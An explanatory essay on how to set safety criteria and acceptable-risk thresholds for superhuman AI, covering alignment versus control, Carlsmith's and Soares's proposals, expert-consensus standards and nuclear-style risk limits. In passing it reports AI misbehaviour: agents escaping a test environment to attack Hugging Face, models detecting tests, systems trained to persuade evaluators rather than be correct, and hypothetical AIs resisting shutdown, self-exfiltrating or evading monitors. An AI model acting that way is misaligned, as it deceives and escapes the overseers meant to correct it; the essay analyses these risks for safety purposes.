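# How to judge whether an AI system beyond human ability is safe enough

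## Why AI systems that exceed people need their own safety standard

A safety standard for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a condition that the system must meet before its developer takes a further step with it, such as training it more or selling it. Such standards usually assume that the examiners understand the work at least as well as the system does. That assumption fails for a superhuman system, which outperforms the best people at many important tasks, though perhaps not all. A superintelligence is a stronger kind of system that outperforms them by a wide margin at almost everything. A superhuman system needs a safety success criterion, which is a stated condition under which the system counts as safe enough for a given step, along with a way to tell whether the condition holds.

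By late 2026, developers faced this problem with their own models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The sources are anonymous and the models unreleased, so outsiders cannot easily check how serious the problem is. But neither camp can probably win the argument without first saying what would make a model safe enough.

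### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, explains that the algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake during training, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

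Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, mostly text. Perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, is used at this stage. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

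Post-training then shapes the base model for use, and much of the recent progress has come from one part of it, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored high. The score may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Developers have also trained models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, which has brought large gains in mathematics and coding.

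The training procedure does not specify what the finished model will do in a situation that training did not cover. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", and that the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a network, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they have no description of the whole network's behaviour that they fully understand. Developers therefore have to run a model to find out how it behaves, whereas an engineer can calculate from the drawings whether a bridge will bear a load.

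Observing an AI system's behavior during training may not be enough to show what goal it has learned. In a small experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal) to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could not have told from the scores which goal the agent had learned.

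### Beyond people in some things, behind them in others

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers the next day and confirmed it.

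Computer security is another such area. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. That month OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Agents seem to do less well at research without a clear right answer. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from the summer of 2026. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but OpenAI's own figures, in Kahn's account, also suggest that agents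 still depend on people. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Yet in more than half of the cases where an agent succeeded at a task of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once, and people handed over very little of the high-level planning.

Bengio and colleagues call this profile "jagged". It is also moving fast. Their report, which rests on evidence from before December 2025, lists mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. That entry lasted less than a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a longer series in *Automating AI Research* (2026), using a measure from the evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It stood at about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024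 and 12 hours in early 2026. (Half the time is a fair measure of progress and a poor one of reliability.)

AI systems already exceed human ability in some areas but not in others. Mills's sources agreed that even the internal models had yet to far surpass people in virtually every field. A standard that waited until they did would come late. Pachocki points out that a system can become very useful or very dangerous by exceeding enough human abilities, without exceeding all of them. A standard also cannot rely on a list of current weaknesses, because the list may go out of date before the next model does.

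### Alignment, misuse and loss of control

A system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers and users intend, or what is right by human standards. Pachocki separates goal alignment, whether the system tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar. A system with only goal alignment would pursue a criminal's goals as readily as a doctor's.

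Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system's help, for instance by having it write malicious code or advise on a weapon. The system may work exactly as its user wishes, and the safeguards limit who can use it and for what.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Bengio and colleagues say it would require three things together. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It needs a propensity to use them against its overseers, whether from misalignment or because somebody told it to. It also needs the opportunity, which depends on its permissions and on how critical the systems within its reach are. Expert views range from considering such outcomes implausible to taking human extinction seriously as a possibility. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that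 current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, partly because agents still lost track of long tasks. That reason has weakened since then, because agents can now complete longer tasks.

An incident from the summer of 2026 falls somewhere among these categories. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alignment training had carried over to only part of the situation. Pachocki noted that the agents respected a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned in training elsewhere. This was a failure of alignment but hardly a loss of control, since OpenAI could still pause some of its training in response. Pachocki expects the line between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour to blur, because a capable agent trained to do harm may well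 go further than its operator intended.

### Where the usual way of judging a product breaks down

Makers of most dangerous products specify what the product should do, test it, have experts check the results, monitor it in use and recall it if something goes wrong. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug makers must submit trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, so the regulator can see what is happening while the risks are still poorly understood. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI compared the shared standards it wanted for AI to building codes and fire standards, and wrote that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system unless they can "robustly align and control" it.

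Several of these steps already work less well for AI. The specification is loose, for the reasons given above. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one after publishing the weights for anyone to download. These problems are serious, but they worsen gradually, and other industries have milder versions of them.

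The expert check fails outright when the product is more capable than its examiners. This problem doesn't arise when a pharmacologist reviews a drug trial, but an examiner who reads a superhuman system's research plan, or its explanation of why a piece of code is harmless, may be unable to tell a sound answer from a persuasive one. Training can make this harder. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct but no better at being correct. One researcher told Mills that models actually smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the existing safety schemes would then stop working.

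Mathematicians trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody has read the whole of it, and conventional written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. They could replace expert reading with a few checkable questions, which Torres (2026) sets out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*: does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and does it do so without exploiting a bug in the checker? This method depends most on the first question, which people can answer because the Riemann hypothesis has an exact formal statement, short enough for them to read and agree on. Nobody has yet written such a statement for "This system is safe to release", so a computer cannot check that claim.

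### Training further, using a model inside the company, releasing it

According to Mills, employees and researchers were arguing over whether to release future frontier models, whether to keep them for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. A safety success criterion may govern any of these decisions, but evidence that would support one can be useless for another.

Model release has had the most attention. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that company policies share conditions for halting deployment plans and capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without stronger safeguards. Release exposes a model to every kind of user, so misuse is a major concern. It also exposes the model to public scrutiny, which pushes companies to fix the problems it reveals.

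Internal use comes earlier and gets less of that scrutiny. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the companies that build the world's most advanced systems to use them internally first. Anthropic already did this with Mythos Preview, which was available internally for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Staff are fewer than customers and easier to vet, which lowers the risk of misuse. But an internal model often has privileged access to the company's systems and does higher-stakes work, so an alignment failure could do more damage there than in a chat window. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In some cases, releasing a model with narrow permissions may be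 safer than using it internally.

This work is often AI research itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI states this as an aim, but admits in a post that Kahn quotes that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. The worry for a safety standard is that a model with a hidden flaw would help to build, and perhaps to test, its successor. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, but they base those decisions on work that agents increasingly carry out.

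The decision to train a model further is the hardest to test, because the further-trained model does not exist yet. Whoever makes the decision has to argue from the present model and a forecast. Waiting for the finished model is also dangerous. METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release do nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during training or internal use. It pointed to research on dangerous pathogens and to nuclear technology, where strong security measures apply long before deployment. Pachocki, who has called for slower development, also wants mandatory safety bars for continued development.

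These decisions all require similar judgements, in roughly the same order. Someone must first define what must be true for the system to count as safe, and how much risk is acceptable, before any test result can count as a pass or a fail. Someone must then measure how far the system exceeds people, because that gap determines which ordinary checks still work. The next step is to gather evidence from tests of behaviour, methods for checking work that people cannot judge unaided, and readings of the model's reasoning and internal state. The developer uses this evidence to argue that the system is safe, and outsiders examine the argument. If it falls short, someone must decide whether waiting for a better one is worth the lost time and revenue.

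## Stating what must be true for the system to count as safe

Researchers and companies have proposed several conditions that a superhuman system might have to meet to count as safe. These concern outcomes for people, the system's behavior on a single task, its values, people's power over it, or whether the evidence has persuaded the experts. The same system can meet one condition and fail another, so a developer that calls its model "safe" hasn't claimed anything definite until it says which condition it means.

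### Avoiding a takeover without giving up the benefits

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the outcome. He says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. In a takeover, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. This could happen without any single AI planning it, if many AIs with different aims went rogue separately and together held all the power, even while fighting among themselves.

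Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved when people have avoided a takeover and gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence. They must also have built superintelligent agents and learned to draw out their main useful abilities safely. "Access" means only that some people could get the benefits if they chose. A dictatorship that had a safe superintelligence and used it badly would still meet this condition.

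Suppose researchers ask a superintelligent agent to design the safety tests for its successor, and it does the job as well as it can without grabbing any power. That agent passes, even if its values differ from theirs. An agent fails if it secretly copies itself to outside computers while doing brilliant medical research. In a middle case, people can use a superintelligence only for mathematics, inside a sealed environment. Carlsmith says they have "handled" the problem without solving it, and that people who never build such agents have "avoided" it. He thinks both options should stay open, since weaker or narrower AIs might supply many of the same benefits. He would also accept losing or delaying some benefits if safety required it.

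This is a demanding condition, but Carlsmith deliberately leaves out four stricter ones:

- Safety at all scales, where people could safely go on to build the most powerful agents that are physically possible.
- Fully competitive safety, where they could do that while keeping pace with the most reckless developers.
- Permanent safety, where no takeover can ever happen.
- Complete alignment, where the AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after unlimited reflection.

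He leaves out the first because he thinks people are badly placed to plan for the most powerful agents now, and would do better with help from a modest superintelligence that they can already use safely. If that system tries its hardest and reports that it can't find a safe way to go further, people working alone wouldn't have found one either.

More surprisingly, Carlsmith doesn't require near-term safety, meaning no takeover in the first few decades. One developer could solve the problem in his sense while another developer's rogue AI is already loose. He admits that a solution isn't enough on its own, particularly in a race, so a regulator who adopted his definition would need a second condition covering everybody else's systems. He also sees a case for aiming first to get safe help from AIs that fall short of superintelligence but are good enough to improve the safety of later systems.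 That goal is probably the most important one for the models of late 2026.

An older view is that only complete alignment is enough. On this view, a superintelligence with long-term goals would pursue them to extremes and refuse correction, so even slightly wrong goals would wipe out most of what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who have long warned about superintelligence, raise a related worry about AIs with alien motivations in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith grants that the worry has real force but replies that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued to extremes. They can limit what the system is able to do, train it to keep rules such as "don't lie", and preserve their ability to correct it. This seems right for AIs of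 intermediate ability, where he finds the worry weakest. For a full superintelligence, though, the reply relies on the system continuing to accept correction, which it would not do on the older view.

### Two strawberries, and then nothing

Yudkowsky proposed a much smaller test, which Soares takes up in *A central AI alignment problem*. An AI must make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, but not necessarily their molecules, put them on a plate, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this closely is far beyond present technology, so success shows the system is very capable. If the system does this rather than pursue some other aim, its developers have shown that they can direct it. Stopping afterwards suggests it is corrigible, meaning it doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down.

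A system passes if it makes the pair and then does nothing more, but fails if it then takes over the laboratory to make sure that nobody disturbs the plate. Soares expects failures of this kind because he predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities at some point start to work well far outside its training but its alignment does not carry over. From its good behaviour on familiar jobs, its developers could then infer little about how it would behave when asked to make the strawberries.

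The alignment researcher Alex Turner criticises the task partly because he doubts that all goals are equally hard to instil. An AI that fills the future with dogs is probably much easier to build than one that copies a strawberry and stops, because some people already care about dogs, while no known mind has wanted only to duplicate a strawberry. He also argues that stopping is unnatural for a learning system, because the habits of thought that produced the first strawberry would tend to start up again and produce another. His most interesting objection is that a well-aligned AI would fail the task, because nearly two people die every second and an AI that cared about them would not want to do nothing.

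Defenders answer that the task resembles what they would most want an early superintelligence to do, which is to take one powerful, narrow action that makes the world safer and then stop. Some critics also find "nothing else" too vague, since the atoms for a strawberry have to come from somewhere. Defenders reply that the developers can stock a room with supplies and count as a failure only a deliberate attempt to steer the world outside that room.

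Turner's point about the dying seems decisive against the task as a definition of alignment, but it is a much weaker objection to the task as a test of obedience. If nobody can verify a system's values, its developers may well prefer one that stops when told over one that overrules them for good reasons, because they can't tell good reasons from bad ones from the outside. Either way, success is hard to verify. A biologist could compare the strawberries, but confirming that the system "did nothing else" would require ruling out everything else it might have done, and the system may be better at hiding its actions than its examiners are at finding them.

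### Pursuing a goal and holding values

In September 2026, Pachocki distinguished goal alignment, such as stopping when told, from value alignment, such as caring about the dying. Goal alignment also includes obeying the right instructions when several conflict, and working out what people want. It has been extremely useful commercially, but Pachocki means value alignment when he speaks of alignment's long-term importance. For a system to be aligned in this sense, its principles have to hold even when its objectives conflict or somebody is trying to mislead it, and whether or not it believes that people are watching.

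Suppose a programming agent finds a colleague's password that would let it finish sooner, and its instructions don't mention passwords. An agent with value alignment leaves the password alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't meet this standard, because their alignment training had only partly carried over.

Pachocki describes two ways to train for this, and each can produce a system that only appears to pass. The first is to score a model's behaviour against a written specification during reinforcement learning. This works well on average, but it depends on whether training covered the right situations. The second is to give the model material that encourages aligned ways of thinking. If developers then train that model hard on very difficult objectives, it may learn to adapt its aligned-seeming thoughts to serve whatever achieves the goal, and so express excellent values while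 acting against them. Pachocki says that the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and that checking whether alignment methods work is arguably more important at present than the methods themselves.

"The right thing by human standards" doesn't specify whose standards. The commentary *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* raises the question of what and whom an AI should be aligned to, and calls the distinction between the two kinds of alignment a very good but partial answer. Pachocki names honesty, integrity and love for humanity, which few people would oppose, but these values settle few hard cases. He also concedes that the boundary between the two kinds of alignment can be blurry, since an agent that really cares about a goal has to work out the intent and values behind it. A published specification helps somewhat because outsiders can compare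 the model's conduct with it, but a company still writes it.

### Aligned, but beyond control

Even if a developer got all of this right, it may still not be enough, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026). Even with perfectly aligned AI, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Their condition is that people keep control of the future, so they propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The first of those limits would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

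Alignment concerns what the system tries to do, while controllability concerns whether people can still correct, stop or replace it. A superintelligence in a sealed environment might be controllable without being aligned. The reverse is also possible, and Yudkowsky has described a design that aims at it, an AI that wants exactly what people would want on full reflection and can therefore safely ignore anyone who tries to stop it. He contrasts this with a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of people's values but lets them correct it.

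Perfect alignment doesn't guarantee control, because even if a system would stop when asked, people have to know when to ask. Carlsmith expects that it could soon become hard to understand the choices AI systems make on people's behalf, and that the systems may understand what people really want better than the people themselves do. A well-meaning system might run a country's hospitals and power grid and explain every decision on request, but in terms no official can follow. The officials could still switch it off, but they couldn't tell when they should. That system fails Altman and Brockman's condition, which a weaker system would meet if its operators could follow its work and had shown that they could interrupt it.

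In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Stephen Downes (2026) objects that "evolving limits" is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the proposal because, as Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. But the underlying claim that alignment isn't enough could still be true.

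A deeper objection is that people would lose little by letting a perfectly aligned system decide. Carlsmith leaves this open. He doesn't count a voluntary handover as a takeover, and he thinks people should perhaps make one eventually, but he wants them to understand much more first. He also worries that confining, watching and altering AIs at will could be a serious injustice if their interests matter morally. Altman opposes a handover more firmly. In a November 2026 interview that EconoTimes covered in *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he warned that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and said that he and Brockman agree that handing it over would be a "terrible idea".

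People have reason to keep control of a system even before they answer those questions. Nobody can currently confirm that a system is perfectly aligned. If people wrongly conclude that one is, they can fix the mistake only while they can still correct the system.

### Agreement among the people who judge

If examiners can't see a system's values directly, a developer can define success partly by whether the evidence persuades them. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a programme that aimed to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI added in a footnote that part of solving the problem was to persuade "the machine learning and safety community" that the team had done so. Even a system that followed human intent perfectly would not meet this standard if its developer couldn't show that it did.

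The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have many copies of it do the rest. To produce evidence that might convince the community, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. If a method found every planted flaw, outsiders would have some reason to trust it when it found none in a real system, though perhaps not if the real system's flaws were better hidden than the planted ones.

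OpenAI ended the programme before it could find out. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team that month and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as reported in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for what lay ahead, in a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. Building an automated researcher is still among OpenAI's stated priorities. Leike gave the original deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The work still falls short of the programme's own criterion. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had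 solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, widened the group of people who must be convinced. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A plan for a superintelligence would pass if the public supported it and researchers broadly agreed that it was safe, including many who now warn against building one. Even a harmless system would fail if researchers remained divided, as they are today, or if they agreed but the public refused. The requirement for public support is arguably about who has the right to accept a risk on everyone's behalf rather than about safety, and technical evidence can't settle that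 question.

One weakness of consensus as a criterion is that a whole community can be wrong, and the danger grows if a persuasive superhuman system helps to write the evidence. The criterion may also be circular, because the best evidence about a superintelligence would come from building one, which the signatories want to forbid until the evidence is in. Supporters can reply that experts already judge new designs from theory and from weaker versions, and that deliberately misaligned models offer this kind of evidence without a superintelligence. The circularity therefore looks manageable, at least if each system isn't too large a jump from the last. Shared error is harder to rule out, which suggests that consensus works best as a check on some other condition, as in OpenAI's footnote.

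### What anyone could observe

| Criterion | What it concerns | Could anyone observe that it is met? |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover, with safe access to the benefits | Human control and the system's behaviour | Partly. A takeover would usually be obvious, but its absence so far doesn't show that the system is safe to use. |
| The strawberry task | Behaviour | The strawberries, yes. "Nothing else", only with monitoring that the system can't evade. |
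| Value alignment | Motives | Not directly. Examiners have to infer it from behaviour, written reasoning and the model's internal state. |
| Control kept even over an aligned system | Human control | Partly. People can practise stopping and correcting it, but it might cooperate only during the practice. |
| Superalignment | Following human intent, plus agreement among experts | The agreement, yes. Whether the experts are right, no. |
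| Statement on Superintelligence | Agreement among scientists and the public | Yes, once somebody defines "broad" and "strong". |

Most of the conditions that are easiest to observe matter to people mainly as evidence of something else. A survey can establish that scientists agree, but people want that agreement because they hope it reflects something about the system. Value alignment is closer to what they want, but an examiner can't measure it directly. A workable standard will probably need one condition about the system and another about the evidence that the system meets it.

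Most of these definitions also describe a finished superintelligence, while a developer has to decide whether its next model is safe enough. OpenAI has come to prefer the nearer question. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says that it moves forward in incremental steps, with continuous measuring and testing, "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". This keeps its judgement close to the evidence. But a company that only compares each model with the last one can, through many small and reasonable steps, end up building a system that it would have refused to build in a single step.

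Carlsmith's account suggests that people must still be able to correct the next model, and that it must honestly help them make its successor correctable too, or tell them that it can't. The model doesn't have to be safe at every level of ability or share all of people's values. These properties are narrower than complete alignment, and developers can look for them in models that exist today. But a wrong judgement about one model can corrupt every later judgement that relies on that model's help, so the developer needs to be very sure at each step. OpenAI asked in 2023 for "a very high level of confidence", but neither its definition nor any of the others gives a number.

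## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

In other dangerous industries, regulators have turned "a very high level of confidence" into numbers. They set a risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm they will accept, and compare it with the estimated risk from a particular plant or aircraft. AI has no agreed threshold. Researchers have proposed a few, but the companies that build frontier models mostly rely on other kinds of rules.

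### Numbers from nuclear power and aviation

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions. The highest risks are unacceptable and the lowest are broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that a risk in the middle region is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The consultancy Risktec lists the limits that hazardous industries generally use. A member of the public may face at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and anything below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. HSE first used the worker limit because it was close to the risk that society already tolerated for high-risk groups.

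The ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 chance of death a year, which is in the middle region between unacceptable and negligible risk. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing an expected 0.3 deaths over 30 years. The operator has to fit the valve if it costs £50,000, but not if it costs £500 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces the principle to a British law of 1974. The usual test is whether the costs are "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits. Critics find this vague and say that it makes companies too cautious.

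Aviation's limit is much lower because it applies to each hour of flight. US guidance, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours a year in total and failed at that rate, they would average one such failure every ten years.

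US nuclear regulators use their safety goals less directly. The goals help them judge whether nuclear plants in general need a new safety requirement, including changes to plants already running. Operators then have to meet the requirement, and nobody needs to re-estimate the total risk for each decision.

### Why these limits do not carry over

HSE warned in its document on tolerable risk from nuclear power that the same limits do not apply to every industry. The limit for members of the public applies to each person's risk separately. That works for a factory because few people live close enough to face the full risk. If 1,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, the factory will kill one of them every ten years on average.

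An AI catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on that risk permits 800,000 expected deaths a year, which is the number who would die multiplied by the probability. In almost every year the actual number would be zero. Even the "broadly acceptable" level permits 8,000 expected deaths a year. A society that ran its AI systems exactly at the upper limit for a century would have about a 1 per cent chance of being wiped out. Expected deaths also don't count the people who would then never be born.

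Safety engineers accept a lower frequency for accidents that could kill more people, as Nicholls explains in a paper for chemical engineers. The published limits also cover all hazards together, so any single kind of accident has to stay well below them. Both are reasons to set a much lower limit for an AI catastrophe. How much lower is unclear, because engineers set the published limits for industrial accidents, and extending them to a catastrophe that threatens the whole population is largely guesswork.

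A different problem with the aviation limit is that it applies to each hour of operation. A company can run a million copies of a model at once, and in a year those copies would run for almost 9 billion hours. A limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would then allow nearly nine catastrophes that year. A limit for AI has to cover all copies of a system together, or perhaps every AI system in the world, over a stated period.

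### Limits that researchers have proposed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In an interview for PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he put it near 1 in 100 million.

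| Annual limit | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths a year if the event kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | UK maximum for a member of the public | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | UK "broadly acceptable" level | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Russell's figure for a nuclear meltdown | 800 |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser limit for extinction | 80 |
| 1 in 1 billion | Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 8 |

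Russell's limits are, if anything, lenient. They are only 10 to 100 times stricter than his figure for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, the limit for extinction would have to be 1 in 10 trillion to keep expected deaths equal.

Russell also says that current systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies an annual risk of around 1 in 1,000. The same article quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the probability that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, and Google's Sundar Pichai as putting it at 10 per cent, but gives no time period for either estimate. A 10 per cent risk spread over a century is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so Russell's ratio is roughly right if Amodei and Pichai had a century in mind, and too low if they meant the next decade or two.

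Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to start by calculating the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, which he calls the "Compton constant" (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own result for a highly advanced AI is 90 per cent, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. He hopes that if several companies use one standard method, the results will create political pressure to act.

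Compton could work from the equations of nuclear physics, but AI companies have no similar equations for predicting what goals a model will learn. A Compton constant would therefore depend heavily on its author's assumptions. It might still be worth publishing, because outsiders could then challenge those assumptions, which they can't do when a company only says it is confident. Somebody would still have to decide how much of the estimated risk is acceptable.

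### Turning a risk limit into rules about abilities

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, compare risk thresholds with the capability thresholds that companies already use. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack, while a capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Evaluators can test for that ability fairly directly, but it is only a stand-in for the risk, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

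One recommended approach is to use a risk threshold to set limits on a model's abilities. A company or regulator chooses the threshold, maps the ways the model could lead to the harm, then works out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back. Suppose the limit on the added risk of a successful biological attack is 1 in 10,000 a year. If ten groups attempt an attack each year, and the model would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, it adds roughly a 10 per cent chance of a successful attack each year. Safeguards that stop 999 of every 1,000 such uses would bring the added risk down to the limit. These figures are invented, and real ones would be contentious, but people could debate each one separately.

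Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its finished model poses is acceptable. And because the risks from cyberattacks and pathogens can be measured in the same unit, the company is less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other. The main drawback is that a company that can't move the limit may be tempted to produce a low risk estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, which seems right, since the company collects most of the revenue while everyone shares the risk.

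European regulators have so far left the choice to the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with developing, selling or using a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Companies must write these criteria down, but the commitment doesn't specify a probability. The Code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission could begin to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026, for example by recalling a model (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

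### What companies use in place of a number

A risk threshold needs a severity and a probability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and Europe, sets the severity lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI describes the acceptable probability only in general terms. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels". The company says it estimates probabilities for several kinds of harm, including loss of control, but the framework gives no limit to compare them with.

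OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its rules on a model's abilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard, it is supposed to halt further development. The company that wants to release the model also decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses them, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

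OpenAI has added a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This margin matters most for loss of control. In the top tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework* for that risk, a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its escape from human control. Such a model could presumably also hide that it belonged in that tier, so waiting for proof would be pointless. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

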